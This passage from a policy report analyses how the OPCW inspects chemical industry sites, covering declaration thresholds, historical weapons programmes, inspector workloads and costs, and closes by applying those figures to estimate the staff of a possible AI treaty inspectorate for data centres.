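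The OPCW could visit more countries without greatly reducing coverage in the largest ones. To reach 60 per cent in 2022, it would have needed to visit 48 countries instead of 42, which would have taken six visits, or less than 4 per cent of the plan. The ceiling of 20 shifts far more visits than that away from the largest country, if that country really has 1,050 unvisited OCPFs. States could therefore raise the ceiling and still send inspectors to most countries every year.

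Many governments would object to removing the ceiling altogether. Without it, the formula would allow up to 53 visits a year to a country with 1,000 sites, more than a third of all visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs at the 2024 level of inspections. A ceiling of 30 would allow such a country about its proportional share and take only ten more visits from other countries.

The limit helps to spread inspections, because visits that large countries would otherwise receive go to others. When the OPCW adopted its present selection method, it expected about 32 countries to receive OCPF visits each year, but its plan for 2022 included 41. The OPCW attributes the difference partly to the limit. Inspections still remain fairly concentrated. In every year from 2009 to 2018, six or seven countries received half of all Article VI inspections.

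The limit is part of the treaty, so the Secretariat cannot change it alone. The OPCW plans to help member states comprehensively review industry inspections by 2028 and possibly adjust them to make them more effective. Unless states agree to raise the limit, the Secretariat's main choice in the largest countries will be which 20 ordinary plants to visit.

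## Whether the declaration rules catch the plants that matter

The lottery can select only declared plants, and governments have to declare only plants above certain quantity thresholds. If many of the plants that could make chemical weapons fall below those thresholds, more inspections will not reach them. The relevant measure is risk capture, the share of all plants usable for weapons that the rules subject to declaration and inspection.

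Risk capture can be low even when the coverage rate is high. Suppose a country has 100 plants that could make a nerve agent, and only 20 are above the inspection quantity. If inspectors visited all 20 every year, the coverage rate would be 100 per cent, but risk capture would be only 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold would raise risk capture, but the coverage rate would fall because there would be more sites to visit.

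If inspectors chose evenly among inspectable sites, a usable plant's chance of a visit in a given year would be the share of usable plants that the rules capture multiplied by the coverage rate. For "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), the coverage rate was 3.1 per cent in 2024. If the rules captured half of the usable plants of this kind, the average one would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of a visit that year.

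Nobody knows what share of the plants that could make chemical weapons is covered by the declaration rules, because nobody has a list of those plants. The share also depends on the quantity one is worried about, since many chemistry laboratories could make a few grams of something lethal but few could make tonnes.

The case for the present rules depends on three premises: a militarily useful programme needs large quantities, it needs chemicals on the treaty's lists, and any plant a government could convert is large enough to be declarable. If all three are true, the thresholds leave out little that matters. They also spare small companies a lot of paperwork. Costanzi (2024) told member states in *Strengthening the CWC Verification Regime* that the treaty is meant not to hinder legitimate chemical activities.

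### Large quantities

The amount of chemical agent that worries governments has shrunk since they negotiated the treaty. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017), a report for the Dutch Clingendael Institute, traces the change using work by the chemical weapons expert Ralf Trapp. During the Cold War the benchmark was often several thousand tonnes. It fell to between 50 and 100 tonnes after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war. Since the attacks of September 2001, governments have also tried to control amounts best measured in grams.

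The thresholds work less well for detecting production of 50 tonnes of nerve agent than for thousands of tonnes, which would require a great many small plants. If a plant makes 190 tonnes of a phosphorus pesticide a year, its government must declare it, but inspectors cannot make a routine visit. If that plant could make nerve agent at the same rate, it would produce 50 tonnes in a little over three months. A plant making 29 tonnes a year, which no government has to declare, would take less than two years. A real conversion would probably be much slower, because nerve agents are far more dangerous to handle than pesticides.

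The declaration thresholds don't catch production of a few grams, which an assassin or a terrorist group can carry out in a laboratory. Continuous-flow reactors, which make chemicals in a steady stream inside narrow tubes, may make it possible to produce more in a small room than before.

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that no inspectorate could visit every laboratory capable of making a few grams of poison. Industry inspections exist to stop governments from equipping armies with chemical weapons, and small poisonings are a matter for the police. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) judges that the treaty has gone a long way towards eliminating the risk of large-scale battlefield use between states. Some national reporting also covers quantities below the site thresholds. Britain sets no minimum quantity for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in its national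 totals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

This reply works well for grams but less well for tens of tonnes, where making fairly few additional sites inspectable would close part of the gap. States already declare the OCPFs that make between 30 and 200 tonnes of a phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine compound, and there were only 176 of them at the end of 2024. Making them all inspectable would increase the number of inspectable OCPFs by 4 per cent. Making all declared Schedule 2 sites inspectable would add 228 sites, doubling the number of Schedule 2 sites open to inspection. Either change would require states to amend the treaty's annex on verification.

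### Listed chemicals

Many entries in the treaty's three schedules describe whole families of chemicals. The OPCW's online database contains more than 35,000 scheduled chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), which its staff wrote for the treaty's five-yearly review conference. A government would find it hard to build a traditional arsenal of mustard gas or sarin without using any scheduled chemicals.

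Syria could use chlorine, which it did not have to declare when it joined the treaty because the gas has so many civilian uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, and because it contains no carbon, a plant that makes only chlorine does not count as an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) either.

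Using chlorine as a weapon is still illegal, because the convention's ban is much wider than its duty to declare. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. This covers even chemicals that were unknown when governments negotiated the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

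Declaring every toxic chemical would make little sense, since waterworks all over the world use chlorine. The OCPF category is supposed to fill part of the resulting gap by covering plants based on their equipment instead of their products. But even at an OCPF, inspectors mostly look for scheduled chemicals. The OPCW advises companies to prepare a complete list of the chemicals on site so that inspectors can check it for Schedule 1 chemicals and undeclared scheduled ones. An unscheduled poison could appear on that list under its correct name, and inspectors would have no particular reason to question it.

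### Size and adaptability

Many adaptable plants are large enough to be declarable, partly because the tonnages of a site's unlisted organic chemicals are added together. A factory that makes 20 drug ingredients at 15 tonnes each makes 300 tonnes in total, so its government must declare it. If it makes only 5 tonnes of each, the total is 100 tonnes and its government doesn't have to declare it, although it may be far easier to convert than a methanol plant that makes half a million tonnes.

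The OCPF threshold also depends on how much a plant made last year, not on how much it could make. A plant that stands idle for a year therefore does not have to be declared, even if its reactors are intact.

According to the OPCW, inspections have shown that a plant's size does not determine its adaptability: some OCPFs can make only the chemicals they were designed to make, while others could make a wider range. Schedule 3 plants usually lack the flexibility to switch to other scheduled chemicals. The rules therefore cover many plants of little concern. Inspections cannot show how many adaptable plants the rules miss, because inspectors visit only plants above the threshold.

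Tonnage is hard to dispute because a manager can add up a year's output. Engineers may disagree about whether a reactor is adaptable, and a government with something to hide would choose the answer that kept inspectors away. The OPCW considers adaptability later, when it weights the random selection of plants for inspection. It reports that the method it has used since 2012 selects more of the relevant OCPFs and fewer of the others. However, this method selects only from declared plants, so it cannot pick those too small to be declared.

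### How the rules would have handled real programmes

The treaty separately requires states to declare weapons facilities of any size. A government that is cheating will ignore that requirement, so the useful test is whether the ordinary industrial rules would have brought inspectors to the site and whether the inspectors would have found anything.

| | Declarable under the industrial rules? | Could a routine visit have found it? |
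|---|---|---|
| Iraq in the 1980s | Yes, by a wide margin | Perhaps, if Iraq had declared the site |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant | Only at the scale the group planned | No, because the authorities did not know what it was |
| Syria's undeclared sites | Mostly not | No |
| Syria's Barzah laboratory | Not for the chemical found there | Unlikely |
| Novichok agents before 2019 | Not in the amounts needed for an assassination | Unlikely |

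The declaration thresholds are best suited to a programme like Iraq's, which predated the treaty. Iraq made its chemical weapons at a large complex near Samarra that it presented as a pesticide enterprise, and it later told the United Nations that it had produced nearly 4,000 tonnes of agent. It bought hundreds of tonnes of thiodiglycol from abroad to make mustard gas. Under today's rules, a site that consumed more than 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would be open to inspection, and the exporting countries would have to report the sales even if Iraq declared nothing.

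Iraq's later behaviour shows how much still depends on an honest declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, its first account of its weapons programmes to UN inspectors was three pages long. The account eventually grew to more than 10,000 pages under sanctions and occasional air strikes. The inspectors had much wider powers than the OPCW has on a routine visit, but after eight years they still could not guarantee that Iraq had no banned weapons left. An OPCW team with 24 hours at one factory would have been much less likely to detect a false declaration by the same government.

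Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. It had built a plant near Mount Fuji to make about 70 tonnes of sarin, but the plant never worked properly, and the group made only tens of kilograms in all. Making 70 tonnes would have taken far more of the listed precursors than the amounts that trigger inspection. But even if each kilogram of sarin took two kilograms of a Schedule 2 precursor, making 30 kilograms would have taken only 60 kilograms of it, and a state only has to declare a site that uses more than a tonne.

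The threshold hardly matters in this case, because Aum would not have submitted a declaration. A national law requiring dealers to report who was buying precursors might have helped, since the group bought its chemicals through front companies. Such laws have become more common. Zanders, Balci and colleagues (2013), in *The future of the CWC in the post-destruction phase*, counted 89 states whose laws covered all the key areas of the treaty. By October 2022 the OPCW counted 122 whose laws covered all the initial measures, which left 71 members without complete laws.

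Lower thresholds would have helped least in **Syria**. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General said that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the former government's programme, and that his teams had visited 20 of them in the past year. According to the OPCW, a sample from one location tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another contained indicators of nerve agents. At a military base near Aleppo, inspectors found 14 large, empty containers. They had also expected to find 75 undeclared gas cylinders, but Syrian officials said these had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

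The industrial list covers chemical factories, so a military base would not appear on it however low the threshold. The OPCW learned about the Aleppo base from chemical weapons experts who were free to talk because the government they had worked for had fallen.

In 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, a Syrian research site. McLeish, in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, identifies it as ethyl ethylphosphonate. The laboratory that analysed the sample reported that the chemical could be left when water breaks down certain Schedule 1 nerve agents, from the families that include sarin and VX. Its presence alone does not prove that anyone had made a nerve agent. Syria's explanation in November 2019 did not settle the matter.

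A trace of this chemical would not make a laboratory declarable, since the Schedule 2 threshold for it is one tonne a year. Inspectors were at the centre only because of the Executive Council's special decision on Syria. Syria had given an incomplete account of the centre and, SIPRI reports, declared additional laboratories and rooms there only in September 2017. An ordinary inspection team would probably have found nothing, since such teams rarely take samples.

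Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. In 2018 an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Members added Novichoks and another class of nerve agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. It was the first change to the schedules in the treaty's 22 years. Until then, a laboratory could make a Novichok without crossing any threshold for listed chemicals, although making one as a weapon was already illegal.

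Listing the new chemicals did more to help inspectors identify them than to get their production declared. A laboratory can still make enough for a murder without reaching the 100-gram declaration threshold. But by 2022 the OPCW had added 34 sets of data on these chemicals to its analytical library, so inspectors now have a better chance of identifying one in a sample.

Only Iraq clearly supports the premises behind the thresholds. The other cases involved amounts that were too small, places that were not chemical factories, or both. None of them involved a government secretly converting an ordinary civilian factory, the main danger the OCPF category is meant to address.

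The known cases are weak evidence that conversion is rare. Iraq's programme and Aum's plant predate the treaty's entry into force, and we only know about programmes that someone exposed. By October 2022 inspectors had made 2,466 visits to OCPFs without recording an uncertainty, but they may have missed conversions.

### Looking beyond declarations

At their third review conference, in 2013, the member states called declarations the "cornerstone" of verification and urged each other to make them accurate and complete.

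According to van Ham and colleagues, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, argued in 2015 that inspectors who rely only on declarations cannot assess whether those declarations are correct or complete. The board recommended that the Secretariat use all available information it can verify, including routine use of open sources. It also wanted satellite images to be used in challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks.

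The modest version of this idea has a lot of merit. If a company advertises contract production of phosphorus compounds and its government has not declared the site, OPCW staff could find the website and write to the government. But many governments would be wary of a treaty body that gathers information about them, especially if most of it came from a few Western countries. The faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion gave them good reason for this wariness. Van Ham and colleagues call some of the board's recommendations bold and say that disarmament bodies fiercely resist departures from established practice.

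The board's proposal would help most with plants that governments overlook, and less with small plants, which the rules leave out even when governments know about them.

The Director-General had also asked the board how states could make sure they identify every declarable site. According to the OPCW, by 2023 states had discussed several of the board's recommendations at great length but had not yet decided on them. States also failed to agree on a final report at the review conferences of 2018 and 2023.

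In 2023 the Secretariat judged that the declaration process was working "reasonably well", though it still had concerns about late, inaccurate and incomplete declarations. Ten years earlier, Zanders and colleagues had described the treaty's rules for civilian industry as among its most underdeveloped parts, particularly on transfers of toxic chemicals and possibly, in future, on new production technologies. Both judgements can be true, because the process can work reasonably well for the plants it covers even if the rules select the wrong plants.

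### Schedule 2 sites or adaptable OCPFs

As long as the thresholds stay the same, the practical question is which declared plants to inspect. One side ranks the danger by schedule and wants more inspections of Schedule 2 sites. The other thinks adaptable OCPFs, which inspectors rarely visit, are more dangerous.

Official guidance raises concerns about both Schedule 1 chemicals and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says Schedule 1 chemicals pose the highest risk to the treaty. India's national authority, the NACWC, tells companies that they must declare OCPFs because such plants can easily be misused. The UK government (2016) says the rules include these plants because they are versatile.

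In recent budgets, states have mostly protected Schedule 2.

| Inspections approved | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| OCPF | 169 | 162 | 110 | 130 |

The seven extra Schedule 2 visits in 2021 replaced seven OCPF visits. The OPCW attributed the increase to continued growth in the number of declared Schedule 2 plants. When states cut 61 visits from the 2022 programme because of the pandemic, all 61 were to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

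Schedule 2 visits have a closer link to weapons and stronger rights of access, and they are also better targeted. Under *15 C.F.R. Part 716*, the US rules for these inspections, the first inspection team assesses the risk at each site. The Iraqi case also supports the argument for Schedule 2 visits, since the programme depended on large purchases of a Schedule 2 chemical.

The schedules are an imperfect guide to which plants are most dangerous, because they partly reflect how useful a chemical is to industry. They also classify chemicals, while the worry about OCPFs is about equipment. Schedule 3 chemicals, for example, include former weapons, but the plants that make them are usually hard to convert to other scheduled chemicals. A flexible pesticide plant with no scheduled chemicals on site may be more useful to a government planning a new programme.

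Which side is right depends partly on how likely inspectors are to recognise a violation at each kind of plant. A Schedule 2 visit takes about twice as many inspector-days as an OCPF visit. Suppose inspectors would recognise half of violations at Schedule 2 sites but only a tenth at OCPFs. For the same staff time, OCPF visits would then expose more violations only if the average OCPF were more than two and a half times as likely to be in violation as the average Schedule 2 site. Nobody has evidence that it is. If inspectors were equally likely to recognise violations at both, OCPF visits would expose more as long as the average OCPF were more than half as likely to be in violation.

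The two sides could agree on much if the OPCW ranked plants by what they can do. If a fifth of the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs, or about 890 plants, were truly adaptable, 137 visits a year would reach each of them every six or seven years, close to the Schedule 2 average. The OPCW could also shift some visits to them from Schedule 3 sites. By 2022, repeat visits equalled 70 per cent of the budgeted Schedule 3 inspections, and all the inspectable Schedule 3 sites never visited were in one country.

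The OPCW could not inspect only the adaptable plants, because it would still have to choose OCPFs at random and respect the limit on visits to each country. Ending visits to the other 3,500 or so would also be unwise, since their owners and governments would soon realise that they would not be inspected. The Secretariat would also need to know which plants are adaptable, which is hard to tell from their brief declarations. Asking for a short description of each plant's equipment would probably help more than a few extra visits.

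It is unclear which side is winning, because the OPCW published the topics of the 2024 consultations on risk assessment and site selection but not the positions governments took. In his March 2026 statement, the Director-General announced no new method for choosing either kind of site.

### Highly active drug ingredients

The 2024 consultations covered production by biological means and also highly active pharmaceutical ingredients, which are drugs that work in very small doses, such as the strongest opioid painkillers. A factory making these drugs can supply a large market with a few hundred kilograms a year, so it may never come near the 200-tonne threshold. It may also have sealed equipment to protect its workers from the product, and the same equipment would be useful for making a poison.

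In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. According to the OPCW, chemists have been able to synthesise epibatidine since the 1990s, when researchers hoped to develop painkillers from it but gave up because it was too toxic. The Director-General described it as more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents on Schedule 1.

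Epibatidine is not on any schedule. It also contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so even the lower 30-tonne threshold for OCPFs would not apply to it. The Director-General confirmed that the treaty bans any use of such a chemical to kill. But a company that made ten kilograms of it for research would not have to declare it under the industrial rules.

States could close this gap by adding the most dangerous of these substances to a schedule, or by setting a much lower declaration threshold for highly toxic drug ingredients. Drug companies would have reason to object, because their recipes are valuable and many of these medicines are essential in hospitals. Governments would also have to agree on how toxic an ingredient must be for the rule to apply. A few grams made in a government laboratory, enough for a poisoning, would still fall below almost any threshold.

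A narrower rule might still be worth having. It could cover only factories that make kilograms of substances about as toxic as Schedule 1 agents, and exempt ordinary medicines. There are presumably few such factories, so the rule would add little paperwork. It would not stop an assassin, but the OPCW would learn where a government could make these substances in larger amounts.

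## What the inspections take in staff, time and money

Lowering the thresholds or visiting more of the declared plants would take more inspectors. According to the OPCW, the 200 Article VI inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. Three inspectors away for four days count as 12 inspector-days.

| 2024 | Inspections | Inspector-days | Days per inspection | Share of inspector-days |
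|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 | 10% |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 | 34% |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 | 4% |
| OCPF | 137 | 1,141 | 8 | 51% |
| All categories | 200 | 2,223 | 11 | 100% |

The treaty's time limits probably explain most of the differences. At an ordinary chemical plant (OCPF), the 24 hours for inspecting and up to 24 more for writing the findings would take three inspectors six to nine inspector-days, depending on whether the work spans two or three calendar days. A Schedule 2 inspection can last four times as long. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit, so a small defence laboratory can take more than twice as much inspector time as a large pesticide factory.

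States approve the number of inspections, but the work required also depends on the type of site. At the 2024 averages, the shift of seven inspections from OCPFs to Schedule 2 sites in 2025 would have added nearly 70 inspector-days.

### Work that the figures leave out

Inspector-days cover only time on missions. Staff also have to plan the trip, prepare the equipment and read the site's declaration before a team leaves, then finish the report and follow up any issues afterwards. The OPCW's *Inspectorate Division* describes one branch that plans missions and maintains equipment, another that manages money and procedures, and a Situation Centre that supports teams around the clock.

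Other Secretariat staff process the declarations. In 2012 they handled 823 documents from member states, totalling 12,264 pages, according to the OPCW. Outside laboratories also have to be ready to analyse samples. At the end of 2024 the OPCW had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to analyse environmental samples. It tests such laboratories regularly.

In 2012 the Inspectorate completed 3,183 days of training, slightly more than the 3,085 inspector-days it spent on industry, even though no new inspectors started that year. It had planned 3,943 training days but cancelled many courses. Much of the training was for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. Nobody requested either that year, but the OPCW has to be ready for them.

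Eleven new inspectors joined in September 2024 and began a compulsory 12-week course. At five days a week, that is 660 working days between them, more than half the time inspectors spent at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) that year.

### How many inspectors there are

Accounts of the OPCW usually put the number of inspectors at about 100. If that is right, each inspector spent an average of 35 days on missions in 2024, including 22 at industrial sites. They spent most of the remaining days on old and abandoned weapons and on missions such as those in Syria. The average would be 44 days with 80 inspectors and 29 days with 120.

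Inspectors serve for limited terms, so the OPCW has to keep replacing them. In 2024 a new intake, Group W, arrived, and members of an earlier one, Group Q, left after holding sessions to pass on what they knew. The OPCW has also rehired some former inspectors. If 100 inspectors each served seven years, about 14 would leave every year, and training their replacements would take about 860 working days in total.

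These averages give a rough estimate of the staff a larger programme would need. Increasing inspections from 200 to 241 a year, with the same mix of sites, would add about 460 inspector-days, the work of 13 inspectors at 35 days each. Raising OCPF inspections to about 300 a year, enough to give every site a 50% chance of a visit within ten years, would take nearly 40 more inspectors.

Existing inspectors could take on some of this by travelling more, since 35 days is a small part of a working year. In its decision on the 2026 and 2027 budgets, the OPCW's Conference expected "an adequate number of inspectors" to be in place but did not define "adequate".

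### What an inspection costs

The OPCW's verification budget for 2026 is €33.2 million, 40 per cent of its total budget of €82.9 million. Most of the remainder pays for administration and for international cooperation, such as training national officials. The verification budget also pays for weapons-related work, so the cost of an industrial inspection depends on how much of that budget one attributes to industry.

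The table below gives four ways of doing so for the 210 inspections planned in 2026. It is based on the assumption that inspectors divide their time as they did in 2024, when they spent 63 per cent of all inspector-days on industry.

| Costs included | Total | Per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 63% of the verification budget | €20.9 million | €100,000 |
| 82% of the verification budget (industry's share of inspector-days without non-routine missions) | €27.3 million | €130,000 |
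| The whole verification budget | €33.2 million | €158,000 |
| 63% of the verification budget and of the budget for cooperation, administration and other costs | €50.8 million | €242,000 |

The true average is probably between €100,000 and €160,000. The lowest figure may be too low because voluntary contributions are supposed to pay for most of the work in Syria, which accounts for some of the non-routine missions, so the verification budget would mainly be paying for industry. The highest figure includes headquarters costs necessary for inspections, but also courses for customs officers and firefighters.

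If an inspection's cost is proportional to its inspector-days, an average of €100,000 implies about €75,000 for an OCPF inspection and €160,000 for a Schedule 2 inspection. The €20.9 million comes to about €4,100 per year for each of the 5,072 inspectable sites.

An extra inspection should cost much less than the average, because the OPCW already has the declarations database, the equipment and the Situation Centre. Between 2026 and 2027, the approved verification budget rises by just under €1 million and the number of inspections by 31. If the whole increase went to the extra inspections, each would cost about €31,000. This estimate is rough, because part of the increase may cover higher prices and the Secretariat may plan to save money elsewhere.

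All member states share the cost of industrial inspections through their contributions. States with chemical weapons reimburse the OPCW for some of the cost of verifying those weapons, but it expects only about €250,000 in such reimbursements in 2026.

None of these figures includes what governments and companies spend on declarations, escorts and lost working time. In 1993, before the treaty took effect, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that American chemical companies feared these costs would be far higher than officials assumed. It judged that the paperwork would be a small extra burden for large firms but a proportionately heavier one for small firms.

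### After the stockpiles

Industry inspections took up about a quarter of inspectors' time in the field in 2012 and nearly two thirds in 2024, although inspectors spent fewer days on them in 2024.

| Inspector-days | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants destroying chemical weapons stockpiles | 7,202 | 163 |
| Other routine weapons-related inspections | 1,373 | 324 |
| Non-routine missions | – | 820 |
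| Industry | 3,085 | 2,223 |
| Total | 11,660 | 3,530 |

Inspectors had to watch the destruction of weapons continuously. Seven plants were destroying stockpiles in 2012, four in Russia and three in the United States, and on an average day about 20 inspectors were at work in them. Across all its work, the OPCW's monthly average fell from 1,402 inspector-days in 2011 to 972 in 2012 and 294 in 2024.

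Weapons-related work fell by nearly 7,300 inspector-days between 2012 and 2024 as the destruction of chemical weapons ended. That is enough for about 870 OCPF visits at the 2024 average, but spending those days at ordinary factories would have meant many more journeys, declarations and reports. An inspector at a destruction plant can stay for several weeks, making one journey and learning one process. States would also have had to keep paying for the inspectors and approve the extra visits.

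The change also affects what inspectors need to know. Monitoring a destruction plant is largely routine once it is running, but a team at a chemical factory has about a day to understand a process it may never have seen. The OPCW has put all its inspectors into a single pool and trains them to work on both industry and weapons, with one unit concentrating on industry and another on weapons and emergencies.

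Inspectors can lose skills they no longer use every year. In October 2024 the OPCW and the United States held a field exercise to practise verification activities that inspectors had not carried out for more than ten years.

### Shorter visits and shared trips

The OPCW carried out the same number of Schedule 1, Schedule 2 and OCPF inspections in 2012 as in 2024, so the two years are easy to compare.

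| Inspector-days per inspection | 2012 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 17.5 | 20.8 | +19% |
| Schedule 2 | 21.5 | 18.0 | −16% |
| Schedule 3 | 12.3 | 9.8 | −20% |
| OCPF | 11.9 | 8.3 | −30% |

The inspections of 2024 took about 630 fewer inspector-days than they would have at the 2012 averages. Most of the reduction was at OCPFs.

The OPCW can save effort by inspecting several sites on one trip, which it calls a sequential inspection. A team that inspects Holme Works, the hypothetical malathion factory, could go on to another British plant, or to one in Ireland, before flying home. The OPCW ran 54 such missions in 2024, 42 within one country and 12 that crossed a border. If each covered at least two industrial sites, they accounted for more than half of the year's 200 inspections.

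Shared trips save fares and travelling time, but they cannot explain much of the change since 2012, because the OPCW already ran 48 of them that year. Even if each one saved six inspector-days, the six extra trips would account for fewer than 40 of the 630 inspector-days. Shared trips also need the host country's consent. In 2012, 12 of the 16 states that received four or more industry inspections had agreed to them, and two others were trying them out.

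Smaller teams are a more likely explanation. If an OCPF mission lasts four days, the 2012 average implies a team of three and the 2024 average a team of two. Missions may also have become shorter, but the published totals are not detailed enough to separate the effect of shorter missions from that of smaller teams.

Whether a smaller team is a real saving depends on how many violations it misses. If two inspectors recognised only two thirds as many violations as three would, the OPCW could keep its chance of catching a violator about the same by using the third inspector to visit 50% more plants. But it made 137 OCPF visits in both years, so if smaller teams did miss more, its chance of catching a violator was lower in 2024.

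Better software saves time too. The OPCW upgraded the electronic tool that inspectors use for their reports in 2024, and by the end of that year 126 people in 66 member states were registered users of its secure system for exchanging documents. Much of the time is saved at headquarters, so the saving would not appear in the number of inspector-days. The Secretariat dropped a planned new version of its declaration software in 2024, partly because too few states wanted new features.

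### What planners expected

Governments began estimating the size of the inspectorate more than a decade before the treaty came into force. The most detailed early estimate is the Netherlands' *Size and Structure of a Chemical Disarmament Inspectorate* (1984), a paper for the Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty. The Dutch calculated how many inspector-days each type of plant would need, and assumed that one inspector could work 40 of those days a year. They arrived at a permanent staff of about 50 inspectors and 90 support staff, plus another 75 to 115 inspectors for roughly the first ten years, while states destroyed their weapons.

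| | Dutch forecast | OPCW in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites open to routine inspection | 570 | 5,072 |
| Of which ordinary organic chemical plants | 500 | 4,441 |
| Inspections a year, all sites | 213 | 200 |
| Inspector-days a year | 2,029 | 2,223 |
| Inspector-days per visit to an ordinary plant | 9 | 8 |
| Average interval between visits to an ordinary plant | 3 years | 32 years |

The Dutch estimate of the amount of inspection was remarkably close, but its figure for the number of plants was wrong by a factor of nine. The match is partly luck, since the estimate allowed, for example, only two inspector-days for a visit to a small-scale weapons laboratory, which now takes about 21.

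Two Canadian papers gave no estimate of the staff needed. *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), prepared by the University of Saskatchewan, concluded that nobody could make one without trial inspections at real plants. *Factors Involved in Determining Verification Inspectorate Personnel and Resource Requirements* (1988) listed what the number would depend on, including how close together the sites were and how much time inspectors spent travelling and writing reports. It also raised the question of why highly qualified people would stay in work that might be "rather repetitive, boring and frustrating".

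The 1987 study described much closer monitoring of ordinary industry than the treaty requires. Plants would have submitted blueprints and regular process measurements, detailed enough for inspectors to calculate a mass balance, instead of today's brief OCPF declarations. Checking thousands of plants this way would have required far more headquarters staff, even if inspectors visited no more often.

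Both governments expected the heavy work of destruction to last about ten years. The Dutch estimated that 21 inspectors would be on duty at destruction plants at any time, close to the average of 20 in 2012. But by then the treaty had been in force for 15 years, and destruction of the declared stockpiles continued until 2023.

Non-routine missions took nearly a quarter of all inspector-days in 2024, although the two governments had also expected challenge inspections and investigations of alleged attacks to need few extra staff. Neither could have foreseen how much work Syria would require.

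The largest error was in the number of plants, mainly because the treaty's intended scope changed. The Dutch counted only plants able to make highly toxic chemicals or their key ingredients in militarily useful amounts, and left out small drug factories. In June 1991 chemical industry associations from several countries proposed random inspections of a much wider range of plants, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The associations wanted to spread the burden of inspection, because plants making dual-use chemicals were mostly in Western countries. The negotiators accepted part of the idea. The United States wanted a narrower definition to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted one to protect their young industries. The final rules cover most plants that make more than a set amount of organic chemicals, whether or not they could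 easily make a weapon.

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that inspectors might need access to tens of thousands of chemical plants worldwide, about 20,000 of them in the United States. The OPCW's figure of 5,072 covers only sites open to routine visits, so the two totals are not comparable.

The OPCW would need to make about 1,480 inspections a year to visit today's OCPFs every three years, as the Dutch had planned. At 40 inspector-days each, that would take more than 300 inspectors for this category alone.

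## What the chemical figures imply for the size of an AI inspectorate

No international treaty yet lets inspectors into the places where companies build artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers have begun to design one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, would model its institutions on the OPCW, especially for dealing with private industry. The main sites would be data centres, which hold the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models (create them from very large amounts of data) and run them. States might want to check, for example, a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches an agreed level (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

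The number of inspectors such a treaty would need is

*I* = *S* × *v* × *d* / *f*

- *I* is the number of inspectors.
- *S* is the number of sites open to inspection.
- *v* is the number of visits per site per year, which is the coverage rate.
- *d* is the number of inspector-days per visit.
- *f* is the number of days a year that one inspector spends on missions. At the OPCW this was about 35.3 in 2024, if it had 100 inspectors.

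The OPCW's figures for 2024 supply everything except the number of sites. For a round 500 sites, they give these results:

| Chemical category | Visits per site per year | Inspector-days per visit | Inspectors for 500 AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCPF | 0.031 | 8.3 | 4 |
| Schedule 3 | 0.027 | 9.8 | 4 |
| Schedule 2 | 0.183 | 18.0 | 47 |
| Schedule 1 | 0.393 | 20.8 | 116 |

The frequency of visits explains most of the range. A Schedule 1 site takes 32 times as many inspector-days a year as an OCPF, because it gets 13 times as many visits and each one takes 2.5 times as many inspector-days. Uncertainty about how many inspectors the OPCW had has much less effect. The Schedule 2 estimate of 47 is based on 100 inspectors, and it would be 37 with 80 inspectors or 56 with 120.

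The inspectorate would also need support staff. The Dutch plan of 1984 provided 90 for 50 inspectors, and at that ratio 47 inspectors would need about 85 support staff and 116 would need about 210. The OPCW's verification budget for 2026 is roughly €330,000 per inspector. At that rate, the two inspectorates would cost about €16 million and €39 million a year.

The ratio gives too few support staff for the smallest estimate. Four inspectors would have seven support staff, but a body of 11 people could hardly run a declarations database, train its own recruits and keep a team ready for emergencies. Some of this work needs the same number of staff whether inspectors make 15 visits a year or 200.

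### How many AI sites there are

The figure of 500 could be far too high or too low, depending on what states would have to declare. One option is large data centres. *Data centers*, a public database run by the research group Epoch AI, listed 99 of them in late November 2026. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total, more than New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they have a common owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, much as the OPCW counts a plant site with several plants as one site.

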